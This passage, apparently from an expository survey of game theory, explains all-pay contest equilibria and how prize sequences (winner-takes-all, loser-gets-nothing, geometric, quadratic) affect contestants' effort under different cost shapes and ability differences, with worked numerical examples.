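4. Working down from the new top score, the algorithm calculates the probabilities that would make all three contestants indifferent. Cara's probability of being at or below a given score falls from 1 at the top to 0.838 at a score of 0.156. It then rises again, reaching 0.891 at 0.053, where Ann's probability reaches zero.
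5. No real strategy can have such a dip, since a contestant can't be more likely to be below 0.053 than below 0.156. The algorithm replaces the dip with a flat line at 0.891, which runs from 0.053 to 0.343. Cara therefore skips this range, and Ann's and Bob's probabilities change so that they stay indifferent across it.

With a fourth contestant, the algorithm would find that person's best response to the strategies of the first three, and continue in the same way.

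A player's best response can be below the top score. Suppose Cara's marginal cost were 10 instead of 7. Matching the top score of 0.5 would then cost her 5 for a prize of 4, so she would do better just above zero, where she gets 0.33. The shift is therefore 0.33/10 = 0.033. In the resulting equilibrium, Cara chooses zero 80 per cent of the time and never scores above 0.033, while Ann and Bob score up to 0.533. Ann never scores below 0.033, so she always beats Cara.

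### Why there is no other equilibrium

The algorithm finds an equilibrium, but Xiao's theorem also requires that there be no others. We can check this for the example by showing first that each player's payoff is the same in every equilibrium, and then that these payoffs determine the players' strategies.

As in a contest for one prize, someone who uses scores close to zero almost always comes last and so has an expected payoff of zero. That person must be Cara, because Ann and Bob must both have higher expected payoffs than she does. Either of them could copy her highest score, beat her for certain and pay less for it.

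If the top score were below 4/7, Cara could win the first prize for less than 4 and make a profit. If it were above 4/7, she would lose money by matching it, so only Ann and Bob would compete near the top. They would behave as in the first step of the algorithm, with a range of length 0.5 that has moved up by more than 0.071. Cara would then lose money at every score in this range, including the lowest, where Ann would have used up all her probability but Bob would still have a third of his left. Bob would need a competitor just below this score, since otherwise he could lower his score without losing more often. Only Cara is left, and she would lose money there. The top score is therefore exactly 4/7 in every equilibrium, which fixes all three payoffs.

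With the payoffs known, we can work upwards from a score of zero, as Siegel does for identical prizes. Bob has to get 0.571 from scores close to zero, where he can beat only Cara, and only when she chooses zero, so she must choose zero with probability 0.571. Bob and Cara compete alone up to 0.053, where Ann could get her equilibrium payoff of 1.71. Ann has to join in there, because otherwise she could get more than this from a slightly higher score. If all three competed, Cara's cumulative probability would have to fall as the score rose, which is impossible, so she has to drop out. She has to return at 0.343, because otherwise a slightly higher score would give her a profit. None of these changes could happen at a different score, so no other equilibrium is possible.

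### What the shape of the prizes contributes

For an arbitrary list of prizes, a contestant's expected prize depends on the rivals' probabilities in a complicated way. With four contestants, let G, H and K be the probabilities that each of the three rivals is below a given score. The expected prize is then

v4 + a(G + H + K) + b(GH + GK + HK) + tGHK,

where a is the lowest prize gap, b is the amount by which the middle gap exceeds it, and t measures how much that increase itself changes at the next step up. For prizes of 50, 25, 15 and 10, the gaps from the bottom are 5, 10 and 25. They grow by 5 and then by 15, so a = 5, b = 5 and t = 10.

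Arithmetic prizes have b = t = 0, so Bulow and Levin only need to add densities. Quadratic prizes have t = 0, so the rivals' probabilities matter only individually and in pairs, however many contestants there are.

With geometric prizes none of the terms disappears, but they combine into a product. Passing one more rival always multiplies the prize by α, so the expected prize is

vₙ × (1 + (α − 1)G) × (1 + (α − 1)H) × ...,

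with one factor for each rival. For prizes of 8, 4, 2 and 1, this is simply (1 + G)(1 + H)(1 + K). At a score where the three rivals are each below with probability 1/2, the expected prize is 1.5³ = 3.375.

The product makes it easy to compare two contestants. At any score, Ann and Bob face the same other rivals, so the factors for those rivals cancel when we divide Ann's expected prize by Bob's. The ratio depends only on how likely Ann and Bob are to be below that score. If both are indifferent at that score, their costs and payoffs determine the ratio, and it doesn't matter which of the others are active. With quadratic prizes, the difference between Ann's and Bob's expected prizes depends on the others only through the average number of them below that score. In both cases, the algorithm keeps track of far less when it adds a contestant than it would with an arbitrary list of prizes.

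### Contestants with equal costs

Xiao's theorem assumes that no two contestants have the same cost. This kind of assumption is important under winner-takes-all, because a contest between three equal contestants has a continuum of equilibria. It matters much less with geometric prizes, because any two contestants with the same cost must use the same strategy in equilibrium.

To see why, suppose Ann and Bob have equal costs but Ann's highest score is above Bob's. If she lowered it to his, she would be sure to beat him, whereas he sometimes loses to her at that score. She would therefore expect a larger prize than he does at the same cost, so her expected payoff must be higher than his. But Bob could get the same payoff as Ann by copying her highest score, so his payoff can't be lower than hers. Their highest scores and their payoffs must therefore be equal.

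Their strategies can't differ below the top either. Suppose Ann were more likely than Bob to score at or below some level. If Bob chose the highest score Ann uses up to that level, he would be more likely to beat her than she is to beat him with the same score. He would then expect a larger prize than she does at the same cost, which contradicts their equal payoffs.

The argument requires that passing one more rival always raises a contestant's prize. This is true whenever every prize gap is positive, but not under winner-takes-all. In the earlier example with a single prize of 100, Cara chose zero half the time while Ann and Bob always tried. A tiny score would let Ann pass Cara half the time, but she would gain nothing because Bob would still be ahead. With geometric prizes, passing Cara would move Ann from last place to the next prize up with almost no effort. Equal contestants must therefore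 all use the same strategy, and only one strategy makes everyone indifferent.

### Two different prizes

Many contests pay only the top few ranks. *Equilibrium analysis of the all-pay contest with two nonidentical prizes* (Xiao, 2018) considers three or more contestants who compete for two prizes of different sizes and have different constant marginal costs. Xiao derives formulas for the payoffs and strategies, and proves that the equilibrium is generically unique. This means that there may be exceptions for special combinations of prizes and costs, but almost any small change to those values would remove them.

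This result covers prizes that the 2016 theorem does not, such as 4, 3 and 0, where the larger gap is between the last two prizes. With marginal costs of 4, 6 and 7 again, the top score is still 4/7 and the payoffs are still 1.71, 0.57 and zero, even though the second prize has tripled. But Cara now chooses zero only 19 per cent of the time and no longer skips any scores. Avoiding last place now wins her at least 3, so moderate scores are worth more to her than before.

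In both of Xiao's papers, contestants agree on how much the second prize is worth relative to the first. *The Role of the Second Prize in All-Pay Auctions* (Cohen, Lagziel and colleagues, 2023) drops this assumption. Its example is a company with two management jobs, a better-paid one in New York and another in Tel Aviv. All the candidates prefer New York, but an Israeli candidate may value the Tel Aviv job more than the Americans do, so the candidates can't be ranked by a single measure of strength.

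In the main model, two strong contestants have the same values and a third, weak contestant values the first prize less. If the strong contestants value the prizes at 10 and 5 and the weak one values them at 4 and 2, the weak one stays out. The other two choose uniformly between 0 and 5 and each have an expected payoff of 5. But the weak contestant can have the highest expected payoff if the strong ones care little about the second prize. If the strong contestants value the prizes at 10 and 1 and the weak one values them at 8.5 and 8, there is an equilibrium in which the weak one has an expected payoff of about 0.63 and the strong ones have an expected payoff of zero. The strong contestants compete mainly with each other for the first prize, while the weak one values both prizes almost equally.

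Cohen and colleagues found these equilibria by running simulations, guessing the form of the strategies and then proving that they form equilibria. They consider only equilibria in which the two identical contestants use the same strategy. Even with this restriction, they describe the strategies as only "almost" uniquely determined and do not prove that there are no others.

### Prize sequences without a uniqueness proof

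The results for contests with known abilities depend on both the prizes and the differences between contestants:

| Prizes | Contestants | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| One prize | Three or more equals | A continuum of equilibria (Baye and colleagues) |
| Identical prizes, fewer than the contestants | Linear costs, all different | One equilibrium (Siegel) |
| Equal gaps | Linear costs | One equilibrium (Bulow and Levin, with Siegel's reservation) |
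| Geometric or quadratic | Linear costs, all different | One equilibrium (Xiao, 2016) |
| Two different prizes | Three or more, linear costs, all different | Generically one equilibrium (Xiao, 2018) |
| Two prizes, valued differently | Two alike and one different | Equilibria found, uniqueness not proved (Cohen and colleagues) |
| Other decreasing sequences | Four or more, costs different | An equilibrium exists, uniqueness not proved in general |

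The last row includes many real prize lists. Prizes of 50, 25, 15 and 10 are nearly geometric, but the ratios between successive prizes are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.67, so the theorem doesn't apply. It doesn't apply to the PGA Tour's percentages or Formula One's payments either. An all-pay contest with any of these lists has an equilibrium, but a second one could exist with a different total effort.

Replacing a real prize list with the nearest geometric one gives a definite prediction, but for a slightly different contest. Xiao's theorem also requires linear costs and known abilities. Siegel's examples show that the shape of the costs alone can make contestants skip some scores, even when all the prizes are equal.

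## Effort when contestants are equally able

Effort is easier to predict when contestants are equally able, because in the symmetric equilibrium they all use the same strategy and expect the same payoff. In an all-pay contest where each unit of effort costs 1, total effort is V − n·vn, where V is the budget, n is the number of contestants and vn is the last prize. If the budget and the last prize are fixed, the sizes of the other prizes don't affect total effort.

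### Deriving the formula

Suppose a contestant chooses an effort that beats each rival with probability q. With three contestants, the expected prize is

Φ(q) = q²v1 + 2q(1 − q)v2 + (1 − q)²v3,

because the contestant finishes first by beating both rivals, second by beating exactly one, and third by beating neither. With more contestants there is one such term for each rank.

The formula follows in four steps:

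1. Someone whose effort is close to zero almost always comes last and spends almost nothing, so their expected payoff is vn.
2. Contestants randomise only over efforts that give the same expected payoff. The payoff is therefore vn at every effort they use, and they spend exactly Φ(q) − vn at each one.
3. All the contestants use the same strategy, so each is equally likely to finish in any rank and wins V/n on average. Average spending per contestant is therefore V/n − vn.
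4. The n contestants together spend V − n·vn.

For example, with prizes of 40, 30, 20 and 10, each contestant wins 25 on average, spends 15 and is left with 10. Total spending is 60.

"Spending" here means the cost of effort, in the same units as the prizes. The four steps do not use the shape of the cost function. *Robust prizes in all-pay contests with loss aversion* (Ryvkin and Wu, 2026) points out that ranking people by effort is the same as ranking them by spending, so the prizes alone determine how much people spend. The cost function only determines how much effort that spending corresponds to.

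If each unit of effort costs 1, spending equals effort, so total effort equals the budget V whenever the last prize is zero. Baranski and Goel credit this result to Barut and Kovenock (1998). With four contestants and a budget of 100, total effort is 100 under winner-takes-all, under loser-gets-nothing, and with prizes of 50, 33.3, 16.7 and 0. An organiser who cares only about total effort has no reason to prefer one of these over another.

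Winner-takes-all offers a first prize three times as large as loser-gets-nothing does, but most contestants don't win it, and those who expect to lose have little reason to try. Under loser-gets-nothing, moderate effort brings a larger expected prize and very high effort a smaller one. With linear costs, these effects cancel out exactly.

### What geometric prizes lose

Geometric prizes pay the last rank something for any λ above zero, so they always draw less than V when costs are linear. The loss is n·vn, which is nVλⁿ⁻¹(1 − λ)/(1 − λⁿ). For a budget of 100, total effort is:

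| λ | 4 contestants | 10 contestants | 20 contestants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (winner-takes-all) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 73.3 | 99.0 | 100.0 |
| 0.8 | 30.6 | 69.9 | 94.2 |
| 0.9 | 15.2 | 40.5 | 69.2 |
| 1 (equal division) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Effort under geometric prizes depends heavily on the number of contestants. At λ = 0.8, four contestants exert less than a third of their winner-takes-all effort, while twenty exert 94 per cent of theirs. In a large contest the last prize is tiny unless λ is close to 1, so the organiser can graduate the prizes with almost no loss of effort.

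In a small contest, the organiser could avoid the loss by paying nothing to the last rank and using geometric prizes for the others. With four contestants and λ = 1/2, the prizes would be 57.1, 28.6, 14.3 and 0, and total effort would return to 100.

Paying nothing to the last rank makes the rule less fair, though, because it is no longer locally consistent. For instance, with three contestants and a budget of 90, it would pay 60, 30 and 0. If the top two pooled their 90 and applied the same rule to themselves, the winner would get all 90, because second place would now be last.

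### Concave and convex costs

Costs are convex when each extra unit of effort costs more than the last, as it does when contestants get tired. They are concave when each extra unit costs less, perhaps because contestants have already learnt the necessary skills or bought the equipment. If costs are strictly convex or strictly concave, an organiser is no longer indifferent between prize sequences whose last prize is zero.

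Fang, Noe and Strack (2020) find in *Turning Up the Heat* that when equally able contestants have convex costs, making the prizes more unequal always discourages effort. With concave costs, it encourages effort. The best prize sequence is therefore winner-takes-all if costs are strictly concave and loser-gets-nothing if they are strictly convex. Baranski and Goel show that no other sequence does as well in either case.

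The proof compares how much contestants spend at different points in their mixed strategies:

1. Start with three contestants and move a small amount δ from the second prize to the first. A contestant who beats each rival with probability q gains q²δ from the larger first prize and loses 2q(1 − q)δ from the smaller second prize. The net change is δq(3q − 2), which is negative when q is below 2/3 and positive when it is above. Kim and colleagues give this example.
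2. Contestants spend the expected prize minus vn, and vn hasn't changed. They therefore spend less than before at the lower end of their strategy and more at the upper end.
3. Average spending stays at V/n − vn. Spending has the same average as before but is more spread out. In technical terms, it has increased in the convex order, which means that the average of any convex function of spending is now at least as high.
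4. If costs are convex, a unit of spending buys less effort for someone who is already trying hard. The contestants have moved spending from where it buys more effort to where it buys less, so average effort falls. If costs are concave, the same move raises average effort.
5. With more contestants, moving money from any lower rank above last place to a higher one also reduces spending up to some value of q and raises it after that. A series of such moves can turn any sequence with a last prize of zero into any more unequal one, so the result holds for the whole comparison.

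Kim and colleagues say greater inequality gives contestants an incentive to "swing for the fences". In their version of the last part of the argument, contestants with convex costs would spend more on average if effort became more spread out without its average falling. That is impossible because the prizes fix average spending.

The numbers below are for three contestants, a budget of 1 and a cost of e², so that effort is the square root of spending:

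| Probability of beating each rival | Spending, winner-takes-all | Spending, loser-gets-nothing | Effort, winner-takes-all | Effort, loser-gets-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 0.667 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.70 |

At q = 0.2, a contestant spends 0.14 more under loser-gets-nothing and produces 0.22 more effort. At q = 0.9, the contestant spends about 0.31 less but produces only 0.20 less effort.

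### Three contestants compared

Baranski and Goel observe that q is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1 over a contestant's whole mixed strategy. We can therefore find average effort by calculating the effort whose cost is Φ(q) − vn at each q, then averaging over q. For example, under winner-takes-all with three contestants and a budget of 1, that cost is q². If the cost of effort e is e², effort is q, which averages 1/2. If the cost is √e, effort is q⁴, which averages 1/5.

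The same calculation gives these efforts per contestant:

| Prizes | Concave cost, √e | Linear cost, e | Convex cost, e² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner-takes-all (1, 0, 0) | 0.200 | 0.333 | 0.500 |
| Two to one, last unpaid (2/3, 1/3, 0) | 0.148 | 0.333 | 0.544 |
| Loser-gets-nothing (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 0.133 | 0.333 | 0.555 |
| Geometric, λ = 1/2 (4/7, 2/7, 1/7) | 0.052 | 0.190 | 0.406 |

Only comparisons within a column are meaningful, because the three cost functions measure effort on different scales.

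Geometric prizes produce the least effort in every column, even though they are more equal than winner-takes-all and convex costs favour more equal prizes. This is because third place gets 1/7 of the budget, so every contestant receives at least that much regardless of effort. Subtracting 1/7 from each prize leaves 3/7, 1/7 and 0, so contestants compete for only 4/7 of the budget. If the organiser kept this three-to-one ratio between first and second place but used the whole budget, the prizes would be 3/4, 1/4 and 0. With a cost of e², effort would then be 0.537, more than under winner-takes-all.

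Paying the last rank reduces effort, but equal prizes among the other ranks need not. They make no difference if the cost of effort is linear, increase effort if it is convex, and reduce effort only if it is concave. This is why loser-gets-nothing, which divides the money equally among all but the last rank, can draw the most effort, while equal division among everyone draws none.

The number of contestants also matters. With ten contestants, a budget of 1 and a cost of e², effort per contestant is 0.182 under winner-takes-all, 0.247 with λ = 1/2 and 0.313 under loser-gets-nothing. Geometric prizes with λ = 1/2 now beat winner-takes-all because the last prize is less than a thousandth of the budget. Even with three contestants, a low enough λ is slightly better than winner-takes-all. For a cost of e², the best λ is about 0.09, which gives prizes of about 0.911, 0.082 and 0.007 and an effort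 of 0.509. If costs are linear or concave, the best λ is 0, which is winner-takes-all.

If the cost of effort is e² and one of the three contestants stays out, total effort under winner-takes-all falls from 1.50 to 1.33, further below the 1.67 under loser-gets-nothing. If the cost is √e, it rises from 0.60 to 0.67, further above the 0.40 under loser-gets-nothing.

No such simple rule applies when costs are neither convex nor concave throughout. For example, training for a race may be hard to start, then become easier, then exhausting. Kim and colleagues note that in such cases the best prize sequence may be neither winner-takes-all nor loser-gets-nothing.

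### Grading, promotion and larger contests

Fang and colleagues apply their result to schools and firms. With convex costs, soft grading curves and weak promotion incentives can raise output as well as reduce inequality, though people often criticise them as signs of laxity or cronyism. The result also fits firms that pay most employees similar amounts and dismiss the worst performers. This policy resembles loser-gets-nothing, since employees lose much more by coming last than they gain by coming first.

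Making a contest larger has a similar effect to making its prizes more unequal. Fang and colleagues find that firms can get more effort from employees by holding promotion contests within divisions instead of across the whole firm. Suppose a firm has six equally able employees, two promotions worth 1 each, and effort costs of e². If each division of three competes for one promotion, each employee's expected effort is 0.500. If all six compete for the two promotions, it falls to 0.463. The average effort cost is 1/3 in both cases, but it varies more in the larger contest because a moderate effort is less likely to be among the best two of six than the best of three.

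Fang and colleagues also find that adding contestants discourages individual effort, though total effort can still rise. Under winner-takes-all with a prize of 1 and a cost of e², effort per contestant falls from 0.667 with two contestants to 0.500 with three and 0.400 with four, while total effort rises from 1.33 to 1.50 and then 1.60. An employer who already has to pay everyone's salary may care more about effort per contestant, while the organiser of an open design competition may care more about total effort.

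### Small differences in ability

The result for linear costs no longer holds when contestants differ even slightly in ability, as real contestants always do. Baranski and Goel prove that if each contestant's ability is private and can take at least two values, winner-takes-all draws strictly more effort than any other sequence, however small the difference in ability.

But a small difference in ability gives winner-takes-all only a small advantage. Suppose three contestants compete for a budget of 1, and each is equally likely to have a cost of 1 or 0.9 per unit of effort. According to Baranski and Goel's formula, expected effort is 0.352 per contestant under winner-takes-all and 0.338 under loser-gets-nothing, a difference of about 4 per cent. The difference would be smaller if the two costs were closer. An organiser who prefers more equal prizes for another reason would therefore lose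 little of the contestants' effort by choosing them.

With convex costs, loser-gets-nothing still produces more effort than winner-takes-all when abilities differ slightly. If an effort of e costs either e² or 0.9e², again with equal probability, expected effort is 0.511 under winner-takes-all and 0.559 under loser-gets-nothing. That advantage of about 9 per cent is a little smaller than with equal abilities. Larger differences in ability could change this, because they give the ablest contestants more room to win without trying their hardest.

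### Risk

These calculations also assume that contestants care only about their average payoff. When the last prize is zero, that average is zero, the same as for spending nothing. Under winner-takes-all, someone who spends 0.5 in the three-person contest is equally likely to gain 0.5 or lose 0.5. A risk-averse person would rather spend nothing than take this gamble, so risk aversion would change the equilibrium.

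Loser-gets-nothing exposes contestants to less risk than winner-takes-all. At any given effort, a contestant's payoff varies only because the prize is uncertain. With three contestants, the variance of the prize, averaged over the equilibrium strategy, is 0.133 under winner-takes-all and 0.033 under loser-gets-nothing. If contestants are risk-averse, an organiser therefore has a reason to choose between prize sequences that would draw the same effort from risk-neutral contestants.

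It could also justify a positive last prize, which is wasted money under the formula. Ryvkin and Wu find a related effect when contestants dislike losses strongly enough, although in their best sequence every rank except the last still receives the same amount. The case for equality with convex costs also assumes that contestants cannot choose how risky their performance is.

### Total effort or the best performance

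Total effort is a sensible goal for a sales manager, since every sale brings in money. It makes less sense for someone who commissions a building and will use only one of the designs. With linear costs, two prize sequences can draw the same total effort but produce very different best entries:

| Expected highest effort, linear costs, V = 1 | Winner-takes-all | Loser-gets-nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 3 contestants | 0.600 | 0.450 |
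| 10 contestants | 0.526 | 0.111 |

Under loser-gets-nothing with ten contestants, no one spends more than 1/9, because that is the most anyone can win. Effort varies more under winner-takes-all, which makes an exceptional entry more likely, but a lot of effort still goes into losing entries. With n contestants, the expected highest effort is n/(2n − 1) of the total, which approaches one half as n grows. Murto and Välimäki (2017) find the same limit in *Large All-Pay Auctions with IPV Bidders*, where bidders privately know how much they value the prize.

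With convex costs, maximising average effort can conflict with maximising the highest effort. For three contestants and a cost of e², average effort is 0.555 under loser-gets-nothing, where the top two share the money, and 0.500 under winner-takes-all. But the expected highest effort is 0.668 under loser-gets-nothing and 0.750 under winner-takes-all. In this example, the organiser of the design competition should therefore give everything to the winner.

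Other organisers want to avoid poor performances. A teacher, for example, may care more about helping weak students reach an adequate standard than about making the best student slightly better. *Turning up the heat* (Strack, 2017) shows that when costs are convex, less competition improves effort in the sense of second-order stochastic dominance. Anyone who values more effort, but values each extra unit no more than the one before, should therefore prefer less unequal prizes. For three students with a cost of e², a given student has a 30 per cent chance of making an effort below 0.3 under winner-takes-all, and about a 9 per cent chance under loser-gets-nothing.

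## Effort when abilities differ

When some contestants are much more skilled than others, the weaker ones may give up and the stronger ones may win without trying hard. A second prize gives weaker contestants more reason to try, but it also makes first place less important to the strongest. The best prize sequence depends on which effect is larger.

### What each prize adds when abilities are private

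Moldovanu and Sela (2001), in *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests*, study a contest in which each contestant knows only their own ability. Elkind and colleagues rewrite the equilibrium effort in terms of prize gaps, which makes it easier to interpret. If a unit of effort costs 1/a for someone of ability a, that person's effort is

(v1 − v2)m₁(a) + (v2 − v3)m₂(a) + ... + (vₙ₋₁ − vₙ)mₙ₋₁(a).

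Here m₁(a) is the average ability of the strongest rival, counted as zero whenever that rival has ability above a, m₂(a) is the same average for the second-strongest rival, and so on. A contestant therefore works hardest when the prize gaps are large and the rivals they can beat are almost as able as they are.

Raising the second prize widens the gap between second and third place but narrows the gap between first and second. The most able contestants usually finish near the top, so the narrower gap reduces their incentive more than the wider gap increases it. For weaker contestants, who rarely come first, the wider gap matters more.

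One of Moldovanu and Sela's examples has three contestants with linear costs. The cost of a unit of effort is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1. The table gives the change in effort from adding one unit to each prize:

| Cost per unit of effort | First prize | Second prize | Third prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (ablest) | 1.55 | −0.32 | −1.23 |
| 0.6 | 0.89 | 0.27 | −1.16 |
| 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.55 | −0.85 |
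| 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.34 | −0.38 |
| Average over all abilities | 0.455 | 0.318 | −0.773 |

Expected effort per contestant is therefore 0.455v1 + 0.318v2 − 0.773v3. Each prize's weight doesn't depend on the sizes of the other prizes, and the first prize has the largest weight, so the organiser should put the whole budget there.

### Why winner-takes-all is best with linear or concave costs

Moldovanu and Sela prove that the first prize has the largest weight for every continuous distribution of abilities, provided costs are linear. This isn't obvious, because a second prize may make most contestants try harder. In the example, 63 per cent of contestants would try harder if the top two shared the budget equally than if the winner took everything, but average effort would fall from 0.455 to 0.386. Only contestants with a cost below about 0.69 would try less hard.

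The proof uses the fact that a unit of prize money buys more effort from an abler contestant, whose cost of effort is lower. If it bought the same amount from everyone, the effort gained from weaker contestants would exactly offset the effort lost from stronger ones, as gains and losses do when abilities are equal. Because it buys more from stronger contestants, the loss is larger than the gain.

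If the cost of effort isn't linear, the formula still gives the cost each contestant incurs. When costs are concave, a given increase in cost produces the most effort from contestants who are already trying hard, just as it does when abilities are equal, so winner-takes-all remains the best rule.

When abilities are known but unequal, several prizes can draw more effort than one even with linear costs. This led Sisak to conjecture that several prizes might also be best when abilities are private but can take only a few values. Baranski and Goel disproved this conjecture for the case where everyone's ability comes from the same distribution. They found that winner-takes-all is then strictly best, however small the differences in ability.

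However, making the lower prizes more unequal doesn't always increase total effort. Suppose each of four contestants has a 90 per cent chance of being weak, with a cost of 1 per unit of effort, and a 10 per cent chance of being strong, with a cost of 0.5. By Baranski and Goel's formula, an extra unit of the first prize adds 1.05 to total effort, an extra unit of the second adds 0.96, and an extra unit of the third adds 0.99. Moving money from second place to first therefore increases total effort, but moving it from third to second reduces it. With two ability levels and four contestants, moving money from third to second reduces total effort whenever the chance of being weak is above two thirds.

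### When a second prize increases effort

Convex effort costs reduce the advantage of winner-takes-all, because the same increase in cost then yields the most extra effort from people who aren't yet trying hard. Moldovanu and Sela give an exact test for whether to offer a second prize. For each ability, they multiply the change in effort cost when one unit of prize money moves from first place to second by the extra effort that one more unit of cost would yield under winner-takes-all. A second prize is worthwhile if the average of these products is positive.

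In the same example with three contestants, suppose an effort of e costs e² times the contestant's cost parameter. The test is now positive. Expected effort per contestant, for a budget of 1, is:

| Prizes | Linear costs | Convex costs |
|---|---|---|
| Winner-takes-all | 0.455 | 0.573 |
| 0.75, 0.25 and 0 | 0.421 | 0.594 |
| 0.63, 0.37 and 0 | 0.404 | 0.596 |
| Loser-gets-nothing | 0.386 | 0.594 |
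| Geometric, λ = 1/2 | 0.240 | 0.449 |

Moldovanu and Sela find that with convex costs the best split is about 0.63 to 0.37, which draws 4 per cent more effort than winner-takes-all. The exact split hardly matters, and Galton's ratio of three to one is almost as good. The geometric sequence does badly because there are only three contestants and it pays even the last.

In this example, two prizes produce more total effort than winner-takes-all, even if the organizer can charge an entry fee to keep out weak contestants. Under winner-takes-all, any fee reduces total effort, so the best fee is zero.

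Moldovanu and Sela describe an exam that most students wouldn't bother to study for, because the top student gets an A and everyone else fails. They also recall that the economist Avinash Dixit offered $20 to the student who clapped longest at the end of his game theory course. They joke that he should have offered several prizes because the pain of clapping rises so steeply with time.

### More contestants, more prizes

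With convex costs, the best number of prizes also depends on how many people compete. *Optimal contests with incomplete information and convex effort costs* (Zhang, 2024) gives an exact condition under which winner-takes-all is the best of all possible rules.

Suppose the organiser slightly raises the expected prize for contestants of ability θ. These contestants try harder, but abler ones try less hard, because imitating someone of ability θ has become more attractive. If an effort of a costs c(a)/θ, the net gain is

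J(θ) = θ/c′(a(θ)) − (1/f(θ)) × ∫_θ^1 f(s)/c′(a(s)) ds,

where f is the density of abilities, a(θ) is equilibrium effort under winner-takes-all, and c′ is the derivative of c. Winner-takes-all is best if and only if J(θ) never falls as ability rises. The organiser then gains most by giving as much as possible to the ablest.

For example, suppose each contestant's ability θ is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and an effort of e costs e²/θ. Winner-takes-all is best with up to four contestants. With five, the best prizes are 80 and 20 per cent of the budget, and with six they are 66.7, 26.7 and 6.7 per cent. With ten, Zhang's formula gives 40, 26.7, 16.7, 9.5, 4.8, 1.9 and 0.5 per cent, and nothing for the last three. If costs are less convex, winner-takes-all remains best with more contestants. When effort costs e^(5/4)/θ, it is best with up to eight.

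Winner-takes-all also works better when abilities vary more widely. This explains why, with three contestants, one prize is best in Zhang's example but two are best in Moldovanu and Sela's, although both use quadratic costs. In Moldovanu and Sela's example, the most able contestant is only twice as able as the weakest. In Zhang's, some contestants have almost no ability, and it isn't worth spending much to motivate them.

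We can also use Zhang's equation for effort to see how well geometric prizes do. A contestant of ability θ beats each rival with probability θ, so their expected prize is Q(θ) = v1 × (λ + (1 − λ)θ)ⁿ⁻¹. With quadratic costs, their effort is the square root of θQ(θ) minus the integral of Q from 0 to θ. Total effort for a budget of 1 is then:

| Prizes | 10 contestants | 1,000 contestants |
|---|---|---|
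| Winner-takes-all | 1.58 | 2.0 |
| Loser-gets-nothing | 0.92 | 1.0 |
| Geometric, λ = 1/2 | 1.81 | 2.8 |
| Geometric, best λ | 1.81 (λ ≈ 0.49) | 17.8 (λ ≈ 0.994) |
| Best possible prizes | 1.83 | 18.3 |

Geometric prizes come within about 1 per cent of the highest possible total effort with ten contestants, and within about 3 per cent with a thousand. But λ has to rise with the number of contestants. With a thousand people and λ = 1/2, the top ten get almost all the money, so most of the others have little reason to try.

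Loser-gets-nothing is the worst rule in the table, although it's the best for equally able contestants with convex costs. When abilities differ, someone with almost no ability usually comes last, so everyone else can keep their share with very little effort.

Zhang also finds that an organiser who can choose the prizes freely should admit everyone and hold a single contest. When effort costs are convex, admitting more people spreads the same total cost over more contestants, which raises total effort. Fang and colleagues find that firms can get more effort by holding promotion contests within divisions, but this result depends partly on keeping the prizes fixed.

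### Very large contests and lotteries

The pattern in Zhang's example holds more generally in large contests. Olszewski and Siegel (2020), in *Performance-maximizing large contests*, find that many different prizes, declining gradually down the ranking, typically maximize performance. Their model allows contestants to differ in ability and in how much they value the prizes, and these differences may be known or private.

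Large contests are easier to analyse because chance differences between groups of entrants average out. As Zhang explains, each contestant's prize then almost exactly matches their position in the ability distribution. The organiser can therefore choose a prize for each position separately, as long as the total stays within the budget. In Zhang's quadratic example, the best prize for someone abler than a fraction q of the others approaches 4q³ times the average prize as the contest grows. The winner gets only four times the average, and someone in the middle gets half the average.

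The shape of the costs still matters. Olszewski and Siegel (2016), in *Effort-Maximizing Contests*, find that when many risk-neutral contestants have concave costs, a few prizes of the largest possible size maximize effort. If prize size is unlimited, this becomes a single grand prize. With convex costs, they find that it is best to give nearly everyone a prize if the first bit of effort has almost no cost.

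All these rules reward contestants by rank, but an organiser who can measure effort directly may get more of it with a lottery. In *Optimal Large-Contest Design*, Valvassori Bolgè (2026) considers a very large number of contestants competing for identical prizes. If the contestants are equally able and have convex costs, the organiser gets the most total effort by setting a minimum standard and drawing the winners at random from those who meet it.

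For example, suppose there are enough prizes of 100 for a quarter of the contestants, and an effort of e costs e². If the organiser requires an effort of 5, everyone has a one in four chance of winning 100. That is worth 25, which just covers the cost of the effort, so average effort is 5. If the prizes go to the best quarter instead, a quarter of the contestants choose an effort of 10 and the rest stay out, so average effort is 2.5.

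For risk-neutral contestants, this lottery is equivalent to equal division with a minimum standard, which means that they have to earn their share.

The British Academy, which funds humanities and social science research, awards some grants by lottery among proposals that meet a quality threshold. Funders usually justify such lotteries by saying that they can't reliably rank good proposals. Valvassori Bolgè argues instead that the lottery raises effort, even when the organiser can measure effort perfectly. But this argument assumes that contestants are alike. If there are several known ability levels, the best rule can have several thresholds, each with its own chance of winning. There can be at most one more threshold than there are ability levels.

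### A dominant favourite

Known differences in ability can greatly reduce total effort in a winner-takes-all contest. Suppose Ann and Bob compete in an all-pay contest for a prize of 100, and a unit of effort costs each of them 1. Their total effort is 100 on average. Now suppose Ann becomes ten times as able, so her cost falls to 0.1. Bob still won't choose more than 100, so Ann never needs to either. She chooses an effort between 0 and 100, with an average of 50, and Bob makes no effort nine times out of ten. Average total effort falls to 55.

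Adding Cara, who is as able as Bob, doesn't raise total effort. In one equilibrium she stays out, and if she and Bob use the same strategy, total effort is about 54. But a second prize gives Bob and Cara something to compete for even though Ann is almost certain to win the first.

Xiao's model of geometric and quadratic prizes lets us calculate how much this helps. Suppose Ann's cost is close to zero and the last prize is zero. Bob and Cara compete for the second prize and spend v2 between them. Ann has to stay ahead of both, so she chooses efforts between v2 and v1, with an average of (v1 + v2)/2. Total effort is therefore close to v1/2 + 3v2/2. With a budget of 100, this gives:

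| Prizes | Total effort |
|---|---|
| Winner-takes-all | 50 |
| Quadratic: 70, 30 and 0 | 80 |
| Loser-gets-nothing | 100 |
| Geometric, λ = 0.18: 82.5, 14.8 and 2.7 | 58 |
| Geometric, λ = 0.5: 57.1, 28.6 and 14.3 | 43 |

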